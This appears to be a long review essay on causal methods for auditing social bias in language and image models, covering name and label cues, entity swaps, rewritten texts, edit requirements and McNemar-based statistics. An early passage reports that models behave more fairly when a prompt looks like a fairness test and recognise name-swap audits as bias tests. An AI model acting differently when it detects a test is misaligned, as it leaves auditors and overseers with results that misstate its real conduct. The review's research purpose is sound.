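The baseline was a third version with no demographic information. The researchers counted how often adding a person's identity changed a choice from helping that person to harming them, and how often it did the reverse. On average across models, harmful changes were 4.4 percentage points more common with the hardest puzzles than with labels, while helpful changes were only 0.9 points more common. With labels, helpful changes were more common than harmful ones by 2.8 points for women and 3.1 points for non-binary people, but with puzzles, harmful changes were more common for both groups.

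The shift remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions, so wrong answers alone do not explain it. All but one of the 13 models in the main analysis identified both gender and race correctly in more than 93% of cases. The researchers conclude that models behave more fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test, though three models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way.

The puzzle also makes the prompt longer and gives the model a second task. Shafiei and colleagues argue that a general disturbance would have increased helpful and harmful changes alike. But the extra work might make a model's responses less considerate of everyone, and the balance fell for men and White people too. The baseline version contained no puzzle, so it cannot rule this out. A puzzle about the four people's hobbies would be a better comparison.

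Names can also reveal that a model is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names, the models described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting, and they always ranked the four candidates equally. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. When the profiles also differed in quality, the models described the task this way without prompting only 2% of the time. How an auditor presents the names can therefore matter as much for concealing the test as the choice between a name and a label.

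### Countries, companies and politicians

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) changes only the subject of a sentence. The audit has about 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, three languages and 12 tasks, such as judging whether a country is a credible diplomatic partner. The subjects include countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. Each sentence contains enough information to determine the right label. For instance, a country whose funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification" is not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

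The model's probabilities for the possible labels give each entity a score on each sentence, with higher values for more favourable labels. The researchers then calculate

δ = (entity's score − average score of all entities) / standard deviation of those scores

and average the result over sentences and tasks. Sweden received +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, compared with −0.053 for the Global South. Writing the prompts in Chinese or Russian reduced the differences but did not change their direction.

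Dividing by the standard deviation makes tasks comparable but removes the size of the effect. Suppose the probability of "credible" averages 0.980 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A country at 0.981 would score +2, even though its name raised the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. The scores are better suited to ranking entities than to estimating how many decisions would change.

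Comparisons between groups of entities need more care than comparisons between two names. Left-wing and centrist politicians had an average score of 0.040, and right-wing politicians averaged −0.052. Replacing one politician's name with another's is an intervention, but sorting the names by ideology afterwards is not, because the politicians may also differ in gender, nationality and fame. For example, women in the sample scored higher than men, so if the left-wing group had a larger share of women, that would account for part of the ideological gap. Elbouanani and colleagues sampled the politicians to balance such factors, which reduces the problem for the factors they considered. Lists of Black and White first names have the same problem, because the names may also differ in the social class they suggest.

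### Stereotypes and political requests

Some tests, such as OccuGender and the one by Zhang and colleagues, set the stereotype and leave the person's group open or unchanged. A characteristic that signals a group is different from a stereotype about the group. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces labels and names with observable characteristics, such as "Person A has wrinkles", and then uses a question about memory to test for a stereotype. The wrinkles signal age, and poor memory is the stereotype. An auditor who wrote forgetfulness into the description would be setting the stereotype instead of testing whether the model infers it from age.

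AI developers' own paired tests often concern politics. Anthropic has reported results on political bias for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens US healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test changes the viewpoint of the request, which is neither a protected attribute nor the user's political identity.

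Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness ratings of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These ratings depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful without doing what the request asked.

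Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes the models' testing, reports that they performed similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity. Another 2026 Anthropic system card has separate sections on political even-handedness and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions about people from different social groups. BBQ varies the people in the question, while the political test varies the request, so a model could write equally good arguments for both parties and still make stereotyped assumptions about an older person.

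### Images

An auditor can change a word in an image generator's prompt and examine the resulting pictures. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BiasConnect* to build causal diagrams of image generators. They generated 48 pictures for each version of a prompt and had another model identify the gender, age, clothing and other attributes of the people in them. If changing one attribute in the prompt significantly changed the distribution of another in the pictures, they drew an arrow between the two.

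They also measured whether balancing one attribute would make another more or less balanced. Suppose 60% of the athletes in a generator's pictures are men, which is 0.1 away from an even split. If pictures with equal numbers of athletes from each ethnic group are 80% male, the distance is 0.3, and the score is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. In one real test with athletes, the score was −0.198 because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. In a later version, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), Shukla and colleagues rescaled the measure to run from −1 to 1, and the corresponding score was −0.40. Across prompts, the rescaled scores correlated at 0.65 with what happened when the researchers actually reduced a bias.

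The variable can also be a setting of the software. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wrote a structural causal model of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator that turns random noise into a picture in 50 steps. At each step it predicts the remaining noise twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the two predictions:

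combined prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

The number w is the guidance scale, and a higher value makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. In the diagram, each step influences the next, and w influences all of them. The auditor sets w and measures how masculine the person looks on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as balanced. Rahman and colleagues used a faster model that approximates the generator to estimate the largest distance from 0.5 at any guidance scale they checked. The distance was between 0.367 and 0.468 for lawyers, whom the generator drew as masculine, and between 0.405 and 0.506 for librarians, whom it drew as feminine. Both exceeded the study's limit of 0.10. The result for scientists, 0.068 to 0.168, was inconclusive.

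These figures do not isolate the effect of the job, because the test sets w rather than the job alone. The librarian's prompt included the words "friendly" and "cozy", while the lawyer's was simply for a portrait photo, so comparing the two jobs would mix the effect of the job with that of the template.

Testing models that interpret images requires another method. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and had an image model redraw each face in ten combinations of race and gender. They instructed it to keep the clothing, pose and background the same. They then had five models choose between two versions of the same photograph. The models tended to pick men when asked who earned more, and women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable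 approaching. On the income question, they often chose White men and often passed over Black women.

Both questions used the same images, so the reversal for gender shows how much the result depends on which outcome the auditor measures. Chen, Huang and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and discarded the 19.2% of comparisons in which the model refused to answer or picked different images. Their results therefore describe only the pairs for which a model chose the same image both times.

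In medical imaging, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, regenerated whole chest X-rays with a different race or sex to test diagnostic models. They call a model invariant if

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z],

where ŷ is the predicted diagnosis, A is race or sex, and Z is everything else that shapes the image. The method assumes that Z is independent of A, that software can recover Z from an X-ray, and that a generator can combine it with a new value of A. Ma and colleagues include anatomy in Z, which is hard to defend for sex, since men's and women's chests differ.

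The generator may also change more than the attribute being tested. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that if a hidden factor affects both an attribute and the image, generating an image with that attribute differs from setting only the attribute. For example, if one hospital treated mostly Black patients and used an older scanner, a generator might add the scanner's blur when it changed a patient's race to Black.

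On synthetic data, Ma and colleagues' test detected 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in ten were biased, about two thirds of the models it flagged would be fair.

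## Effectiveness, precision and consistency as requirements on a test

To attribute a change in output to race, sex or a stereotype, an auditor has to show that the edit to the prompt changed that variable and nothing else that matters. Zhang and colleagues, who study whether stereotypes make language models misread a text, set three requirements for such edits:

- Effectiveness: the edit reliably sets the intended value. A passage meant to contradict a stereotype has to contradict it unambiguously.
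- Precision: the edit changes only the words that carry the variable, such as a character's gender or age. Topic, sentiment and background details stay the same.
- Consistency: the auditor edits every version of a passage to the same extent, for example by replacing the same number of tokens and keeping the sentence structure.

### Deriving the requirements

Let R be the version of the text that the auditor submits, 0 or 1. C is the variable that the auditor wants to set, W is everything else in the text that affects the output, and Y is the output. The arrows run R → C → Y and R → W → Y. If the two influences add up, the average difference in output between the versions is

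β × (change in C) + γ × (change in W),

where β is the effect of C, which the auditor wants to know, and γ is the effect of W.

Suppose β is −3 points, as for the name in the résumé example. Effectiveness concerns the arrow R → C. If a script swaps the names but misses the half written in capitals, the average change in C is 0.5 and the auditor measures −1.5 points. Precision concerns the arrow R → W. If the script swaps every name but also changes the applicant's address to one in a poorer district, and this lowers the score by 2 points, the auditor measures −5 points.

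Inconsistent editing also works through R → W. Suppose the auditor leaves one résumé as the applicant wrote it and has a language model put the other name into the second copy. If the language model also corrects the spelling, and good spelling is worth 2 points, the auditor measures −1.

Zhang and colleagues warn that imprecise edits introduce new confounders. The diagram supports this, because the path C ← R → W → Y has the same shape as the path through the designer's intention in the template example. But reweighting can't remove the confounding here, because C and W change together in every pair. Assigning the versions at random doesn't remove it either.

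Precision compares each edited text with the original, while consistency compares the edited texts with each other. In the equation above, a change that occurs in both versions cancels out. If the language model had rewritten both résumés and corrected the spelling in both, the auditor would have measured −3, although neither edit was precise.

The table gives an invented pair that meets each requirement and one that fails it.

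| Requirement | Meets it | Fails it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | "Maria is applying" / "Michael is applying" | "Jordan is applying" / "Taylor is applying" | Both names are common for women and men |
| Precision | "She captained the chess team" / "He captained the chess team" | "She captained the netball team" / "He captained the rugby team" | The sport changes along with the gender |
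| Consistency | "The boy explained the sum to the girl" / "The girl explained the sum to the boy" | "The boy explained the sum to the girl" / "It was the girl who explained to the boy how the sum worked" | The second version is longer and has a different structure |

### Other meanings of "consistency"

In causal inference, "consistency" usually means something different. Under the consistency rule, if X has the value x for unit u, then the potential outcome Y_x(u) equals the actual outcome Y(u). In an SCM this follows from the definition of an intervention, since setting X to the value it already has changes nothing.

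A researcher has to know what "X = x" refers to before applying the rule. A prompt can convey that a patient is female through a label, a name or a pronoun. If the label lowers a score by 1 point and the name lowers it by 4, then do(gender = female) has no single outcome until the researcher specifies the wording. Using each of these two wordings half the time lowers the score by 2.5 points on average, but that average applies only to that mixture.

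Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate "treatment variation irrelevance", the epidemiologists' term for the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same outcome. They list three responses from the causal inference literature. A researcher can specify the intervention more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or define a meaningful average over them.

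Equal editing does not guarantee that the consistency rule applies. Replacing "male" with "female" changes one word in each version, but the effect may differ from that of changing the pronouns. Conversely, if the auditor defines the treatment as one of two exact texts, the rule holds even when one text is twice as long as the other. (A further use of the word, for agreement between descriptions at different levels of detail, such as "race" and "name", belongs to a separate debate.)

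### The same problem in survey research

Political scientists faced this problem in survey experiments before it came up in audits of language models. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses a survey about a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not, and all say whether they would support attacking it. But people who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe, so their answers may reflect its location as well as its government.

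Dafoe and colleagues call two versions information equivalent if

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i,

where Z is the version and Bᵢ is what the respondent believes about the background of the scenario. (In this formula B and Z do not mean what they mean in Zhang and colleagues' diagram.) Information equivalence is a testable consequence of the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the version affects the answer only through the belief the researcher wants to study. In the notation above, this rules out R → W → Y, so it does the work of precision. A companion assumption corresponds to effectiveness: the version must change that belief for some respondents, and never in the wrong direction. In the review by Dafoe and colleagues, only 14% of survey experiments of this kind showed any awareness of the problem.

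If the exclusion restriction holds, a researcher can correct for a weak cue by dividing the measured effect by the share of cases in which the model registered the cue. If a name changes the perceived race in 30% of cases and lowers the average score by 0.9 points, the effect in those cases is −3 points. But the division also magnifies any lack of precision. Suppose perceived race accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.9 points, and a class signal in the name accounts for the rest. The true effect of perceived race is then −1 point, but the calculation gives −3. This problem is serious for name tests because models often fail to connect a name with a race.

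Dafoe and colleagues also predict which background beliefs will shift. Respondents who know roughly which attributes go together in the real world will update their beliefs to match, so the contaminants in an experiment should resemble the confounders in observational data on the same question. The prediction plausibly applies to language models too, because they learn from text in which these attributes occur together. For race and hiring, the likely contaminants would be class, education and neighbourhood.

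### Names that also signal class

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports how 11,530 people in the United States perceived 1,000 names. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than White names. One of the five surveys stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Giving two résumés identical qualifications therefore reduces the difference in perceived class but does not remove it.

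Language models differ greatly in the social status they infer from such names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, tested what several models inferred from its names, and all of them identified the intended race. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, Qwen classified none of them that way, and no model classified a White name as lower status. The same list of names can therefore be precise for one model and imprecise for another.

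Even a strong class signal distorts the estimate only if the model uses class in the decision being tested. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) separates a model's association of surnames with status from its use of that association in decisions. For example, a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring applicants who have that surname.

An auditor could try to match Black and White names on perceived class, but Crabtree and colleagues found that the class ratings of the two sets of names barely overlapped, so few close matches are available. Matching can also weaken the racial signal, so making a test more precise can reduce its effectiveness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis showing that people perceive a name as less distinctively Black if highly educated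 Black mothers commonly give it to their children.

Some researchers keep the names and make a narrower claim. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, describes its names as a joint cue for race and class. It found no effect of the names and does not claim to know whether race, class or both had no influence. Two effects could cancel out to give a null result, for instance if a model favours Black applicants and also favours people who seem wealthier. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, treats holding class equal in a test of racial bias as a choice of estimand, not as a condition of credible inference.

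Adding background details can also fail because of timing. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* notes that the recipient of an email sees the sender's name before deciding whether to open it, and sees the other details only after opening it. A language model that receives a whole résumé in one prompt has all the details before it answers. An AI agent that chooses which emails to open would be in the same position as the human recipient.

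### Pronouns and rewritten texts

Swapping "he" and "she" has little effect on the grammar of an English sentence, although a script has to turn "her" into "him" in some places and "his" in others. Changing "she" to "they" has more effect. For example, "The doctor called the nurse because she was late" becomes "because they were late", which changes the verb and adds a reading in which both people were late. If a model then misidentifies the latecomer more often, the cause may be the ambiguity rather than the person's gender. A sentence about only one person would avoid this ambiguity.

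A language model that edits a text can make changes that are harder to spot. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied what reward models respond to by having GPT-4o rewrite texts to change only one attribute. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. When it made a negative film review positive, it changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's rating of 2.

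The researchers address this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's, so that both texts contain the changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites a text.

They tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it.

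The method can also cancel a change of meaning. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". The change from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend is an error, but both rewrites contain it.

Double rewriting assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption could easily fail in a bias test. If a language model writes more warmly whenever it rewrites a patient as Black, only the Black version will have that warmth, and the test will attribute its effect to race.

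Reber and colleagues detect imperfect rewrites by checking whether the second rewrite restores the original distribution of scores. This check may miss some of them, because if the first rewrite makes the tone warmer and the second makes it cooler, the tone can end up where it started.

Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 remove details such as gender, geography and specific policies from real sentences, so that the name of any politician or company could be swapped in. For Llama-3-70B, bias scores from these sentences had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 with scores from synthetic ones. But GPT-5.1 also wrote the synthetic sentences, so the comparison might not reveal a distortion that it introduced into both sets.

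### "Has PTSD" and "has wavy hair"

One passage from Zhang and colleagues describes two neighbours who receive distressing news. Person A has to calm Person B, who might otherwise break the coffee table, and the model must identify who reacted violently. In the version that contradicts the stereotype, Person A "has PTSD" and Person B "has wavy hair". Swapping the two descriptions makes the passage fit the stereotype.

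This pair would be poor as a simple substitution. One phrase names a medical condition that could affect how a person takes bad news, and the other describes someone's appearance and may suggest a sex or ethnicity. The phrases also differ in word frequency, which Zhang and colleagues list among the confounders they want to eliminate.

The swap solves much of this problem. Both phrases occur in both versions, so the effects of their length and frequency cancel out, and the correct answer is always Person B. The passage states who reacted violently, so a model that picks Person A has misread it, even if people with PTSD did react violently more often.

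The neutral version gives both neighbours the same kind of attribute, so one phrase disappears and a comparison with this version loses this protection. The three comparisons also involve different amounts of editing. With two possible attributes, moving from the stereotyped to the anti-stereotyped version changes both neighbours' descriptions, while moving from the neutral version to either of the others changes only one. The sizes of the measured differences are therefore not strictly comparable.

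### When a contradicted stereotype makes text improbable

The swap leaves one difference between the passages that better editing cannot remove. If the training data describe people with PTSD as agitated more often than as calming others, the model assigns a lower probability to the anti-stereotyped passage as a whole, even though it contains the same words. Language models may misread improbable text more often, whatever its subject. The passage's probability P may therefore be either a contaminant, and so part of W, or a mediator on the path B → P → H, where B is the model's bias state and H is the error.

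If the passage is improbable because it contradicts the stereotype, P is a mediator. A language model learns a stereotype at least partly as a pattern of which words tend to occur together, so holding P fixed would remove much of what the test is meant to measure. But if the passage is improbable because of a rare word or an awkward construction, P is a contaminant, because the edit affects P without involving the stereotype.

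An auditor could measure how much of the effect is specific to social stereotypes by adding passages on other subjects. Suppose a model misreads 6% of stereotyped passages and 12% of anti-stereotyped ones. It also misreads 6% of ordinary passages about animals and 10% of surprising ones, such as a mouse chasing a cat. Suppose too that the drop in probability from ordinary to surprising passages is the same as from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped ones. Surprise would then account for 4 of the 6 percentage points, and 2 would be specific to the stereotype. All 6 would still count as part of the bias effect, because the model would make errors twice as often about people who defy the stereotype. The split would help a developer decide whether to improve the model's reading in general or its treatment of social groups.

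Some text is improbable for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". They then had models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families classify the sentences' sentiment. On one of their three datasets, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the label was "White" than on average across the groups.

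Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from what readers assume. American writers often mention that a person is Black but not that a person is White, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase. The experiments did not vary how unusual the wording was, so this remains a hypothesis. The gaps between groups were also much smaller in some newer models. The average gap between the highest and lowest group was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B.

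Markedness can also make text that fits a stereotype less probable than text that contradicts it. People write "female CEO" more readily than "male CEO" because they expect a CEO to be a man. An auditor therefore can't assume that the less probable text is the one that contradicts the stereotype.

Leaving "White" unstated would make the text more natural, but the two versions would no longer be edited equally, and the omission may not convey that the person is White. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the race of users who had given no hint of it, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 almost always answered "White", whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown".

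### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Most of the available evidence measures the effects of unintended changes, not how many prompt pairs contain them. Yang and colleagues compare the edit under test with a paraphrase that changes the same proportion of tokens. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about whether a patient needed a clinic visit in 5% of cases, while paraphrasing 60% changed it in 13%. An auditor who edited one version lightly and the other heavily could mistake such changes in the answer for bias.

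They applied this comparison to MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical texts where earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrase produced. All five involved more colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models, and none involved gender.

Comparing the edit with repeated runs of the same prompt would have been too lenient. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than random sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed the output no more than the paraphrase did.

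These results do not show that the models ignore gender. A paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes the threshold for detecting an effect too high, and 100 texts are too few to detect small effects. On DiscrimEval, a set of high-stakes decisions about people, the effect of describing someone as Black reached 1.00 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. With 70 scenarios, even this effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase.

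Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender in a biography, whether from male to female or the reverse, changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But making the person described female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. As in the triage test, the direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number.

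### Checking what a cue conveys

A manipulation check tests whether a cue conveys the intended attribute. *Fairness Is Not Enough* asked each model to infer the gender and ethnicity of every name in the study. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models evaluate start-up founders, had ChatGPT generate 36 names but did not check how people or prediction tools perceived them. The study used three names for each combination of gender and origin, so a single misread name would affect a third of the prompts for that combination. Explicit labels also need checking, since OLMo-2 identified only 65.1% of the users described as Black.

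To check precision, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about background features that should be the same in both versions. For a résumé, the auditor could ask the model to guess the applicant's parental income or childhood neighbourhood. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) paired a study of how people perceive names with an audit of US state legislators, so the researchers knew what else the names might have conveyed.

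A model asked what a cue signals may give answers that reflect the same associations the test is meant to measure. *AgentFairBench* acknowledges this drawback and, for that reason, also used a panel of people. For an audit of a language model, though, the model's reading of the cue matters more than a human's. The harder problem is that the model's guess when asked directly may not match what it uses when it makes a decision.

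Dafoe and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by redesigning the scenario. Asking respondents to think about it in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details equalised beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. A third design, in which the attribute arises by chance within the story, tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs, though it raised other issues. An auditor could use this design for disability by describing a person who lost a hand in a lift accident, but it has no obvious equivalent for race.

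Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues for each group. In the diagram, each kind of cue brings its own unwanted features W, so the auditor no longer has to rely on pairs in which C always changes with the same W. The cues have to differ in kind, since a second list of names will probably carry the same class signal as the first. Agreement between the results for a name and a label is more informative, though both may still suggest class. Tonneau and colleagues also advise reporting each cue's result separately, along with the range, because a pooled average would hide disagreement between cues.

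## Measuring the effect from paired outputs

After editing the texts properly, an auditor must still estimate the bias effect from the model's answers and decide whether chance could explain it. The Bias Intervention Dataset (BID) of Zhang and colleagues covers every step from a short passage to a statistical test. The outcome it measures is a faithfulness hallucination, an answer that contradicts the text in the prompt.

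### From passage to test result

The templates are rewritten scenarios from BBQ. Each has two main characters, whose attributes are left blank, and at least one bystander without a social attribute. In the template about the neighbours with PTSD and wavy hair, the bystander is a friend with a guitar. Filling in the blanks produces the pro-stereotype, anti-stereotype and neutral (non-stereotype) versions. Changing only the blanks is meant to make the edits effective, precise and consistent.

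The model then picks who reacted violently from four people listed in random order. Only one answer fits the passage. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong answer an unfairness hallucination if the model picks the neighbour with the contrasting attribute, and a common hallucination otherwise.

H is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The individual causal effect (ICE) for one passage is

ICE = H under do(B = Pro) − H under do(B = Anti),

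where B is the bias state. A value of −1 means that the model misread only the anti-stereotype version. Averaging over all passages gives the average effect, which equals the difference between the two error rates. Here are invented results for 1,000 passages:

| | Anti-stereotype version right | Anti-stereotype version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotype version right | 850 | 70 |
| Pro-stereotype version wrong | 30 | 50 |

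The error rates are 8% for the pro-stereotype version and 12% for the anti-stereotype version, so the average effect is −4 percentage points. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 100 discordant pairs, those in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the bias state had no effect on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that number:

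(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16.

If the average effect were zero, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 16 is strong evidence of an effect.

### Results for seven models

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. Every model made the most errors on anti-stereotype passages and the fewest on pro-stereotype ones. GPT-4o-mini's error rate stayed below 6% in all three versions, while Llama-3.2, the smallest model, exceeded 20%.

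BID covers stereotypes about age, disability, socioeconomic status, religion and gender. Seven models and three pairs of versions give 105 comparisons, and the researchers report significant effects in 85. Anti-stereotype passages caused significantly more errors than non-stereotype ones in 34 of 35 comparisons, and more than pro-stereotype ones in 32 of 35. The researchers also report that pro-stereotype passages reduced errors relative to non-stereotype ones in 19 of 35. However, the results table has 20 values beyond the threshold for this last pair, and in two of them, GPT-4o-mini on gender and Llama-3.2 on disability, the pro-stereotype passages caused more errors.

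The bias state significantly affected unfairness hallucinations in all seven models and common hallucinations in none. Model confidence was also higher for unfairness hallucinations than for common ones, and almost as high as for correct answers. Software that detects errors by low confidence would therefore be more likely to miss unfairness hallucinations.

The contrast between the two kinds of error fits the idea that stereotypes cause the misreading, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Anything that made the passage harder to read, such as improbable wording, would probably cause more confusion between the two neighbours than mistaken choices of the friend with the guitar, because the story is about the neighbours. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that common hallucinations are unaffected. If they were rarer, with 14 discordant pairs in one direction and 6 in the other,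 the statistic would be only 3.2, even though the proportions are the same as in the example above.

### Why the test statistic is not an effect size

Zhang and colleagues summarise each comparison by what they call unified causal significance (UCS), which is McNemar's statistic with a plus or minus sign for the direction. They read a larger value as a stronger effect. But the same effect can produce very different values:

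| Pairs | Only pro-stereotype version wrong | Only anti-stereotype version wrong | Difference in error rates | Size of UCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 4 points | 40 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 70 | 4 points | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 4 points | 8 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 700 | 4 points | 160 |

The size of the UCS is n × d² / q, where n is the number of pairs, d is the difference in error rates and q is the share of pairs that are discordant. For fixed d and q, it grows in proportion to n. BID has about twice as many entries on age as on gender, so the same d and q would give a UCS about twice as large for age.

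Dividing by q also distorts comparisons between models. A model that makes few errors has few discordant pairs, so a given difference in error rates produces a larger UCS. Zhang and colleagues average each model's five UCS values and conclude that the causal effect doesn't follow overall performance. For non-stereotype against anti-stereotype passages, for example, the average is 46.5 for GPT-4o-mini, which makes few errors, and 17.1 for Llama-3, which makes many. GPT-4o-mini could have the higher average even if its difference in error rates is smaller.

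The UCS gives only a range for the size of the effect. The largest UCS in the study is 158.5, for Mistral on disability. If each of the 1,840 disability entries is one pair, that score is consistent with any difference in error rates between 8.6 and 29 percentage points.

Distinguishing statistical significance from effect size is especially important in very large audits, where even tiny differences can be significant. With 1.9 billion data points, Elbouanani and colleagues found that newer Qwen models were significantly more biased than older ones of the same size (p < 0.01), but the difference was only 0.054 standard deviations.

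Two apparent mistakes in the paper make BID's results harder to use. By the definition of the ICE, and according to the paper's appendix, more errors on anti-stereotype passages should give a negative UCS. According to the caption of the results table, they give a positive one. The caption must be right, because error rates were highest on anti-stereotype passages and the values for this comparison are nearly all positive. The other mistake is in the size of the dataset, which the text gives as 11,032 entries. The 1,594 entries on gender are reported as 13.46% of the total, which implies about 11,840, and the figures for religion and disability imply nearly the same total.

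### What one answer per version hides

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. This removes most of the randomness but in effect rounds the model's probabilities to 0 or 1. Suppose a model must choose between two people and has a 45% chance of error on one version of the prompt and 55% on the other. Greedy decoding gives one right and one wrong answer, which is the largest possible individual effect, although the chances of error differ by only 10 points. If the chances were 10% and 40%, both answers would be right and the individual effect would be zero, despite a difference of 30 points. Partly for this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Temperature zero does not always remove the noise either. In *BiAxisBias*, 6.3% of selections changed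 between identical prompts at temperature zero.

Sampling a single answer at a normal temperature instead makes some pairs discordant by chance. If a model has a 12% chance of error on both versions, this will happen in about 21% of pairs (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). McNemar's test allows for this because chance differences in the two directions balance out on average, but the effect measured for any one pair means very little. To reduce this noise, the auditor can sample several answers to each version and compare the error rates. In one of Miller's examples, taking two answers instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and taking six reduces it by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the system reveals the probability of each answer option, the auditor can use those probabilities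 instead of sampling repeatedly.

Opposite effects can also cancel out, as in the hiring and triage tests. Zhang and colleagues say there is no causation when a model gives the same result under every bias state, but their test assumes only that the individual effects sum to zero. Three of the 105 values in their table are 0.0, and a reader can't tell whether the bias state changed no answers or changed equal numbers in each direction. Publishing the number of answers changed in each direction would show which occurred.

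The number of comparisons matters less here, because chance could explain some individual results but not the overall pattern. If no effects existed, about five of 105 tests would be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to about 12.2. In Zhang and colleagues' table, 59 comparisons exceed that threshold, including 26 of the 35 between non-stereotype and anti-stereotype passages.

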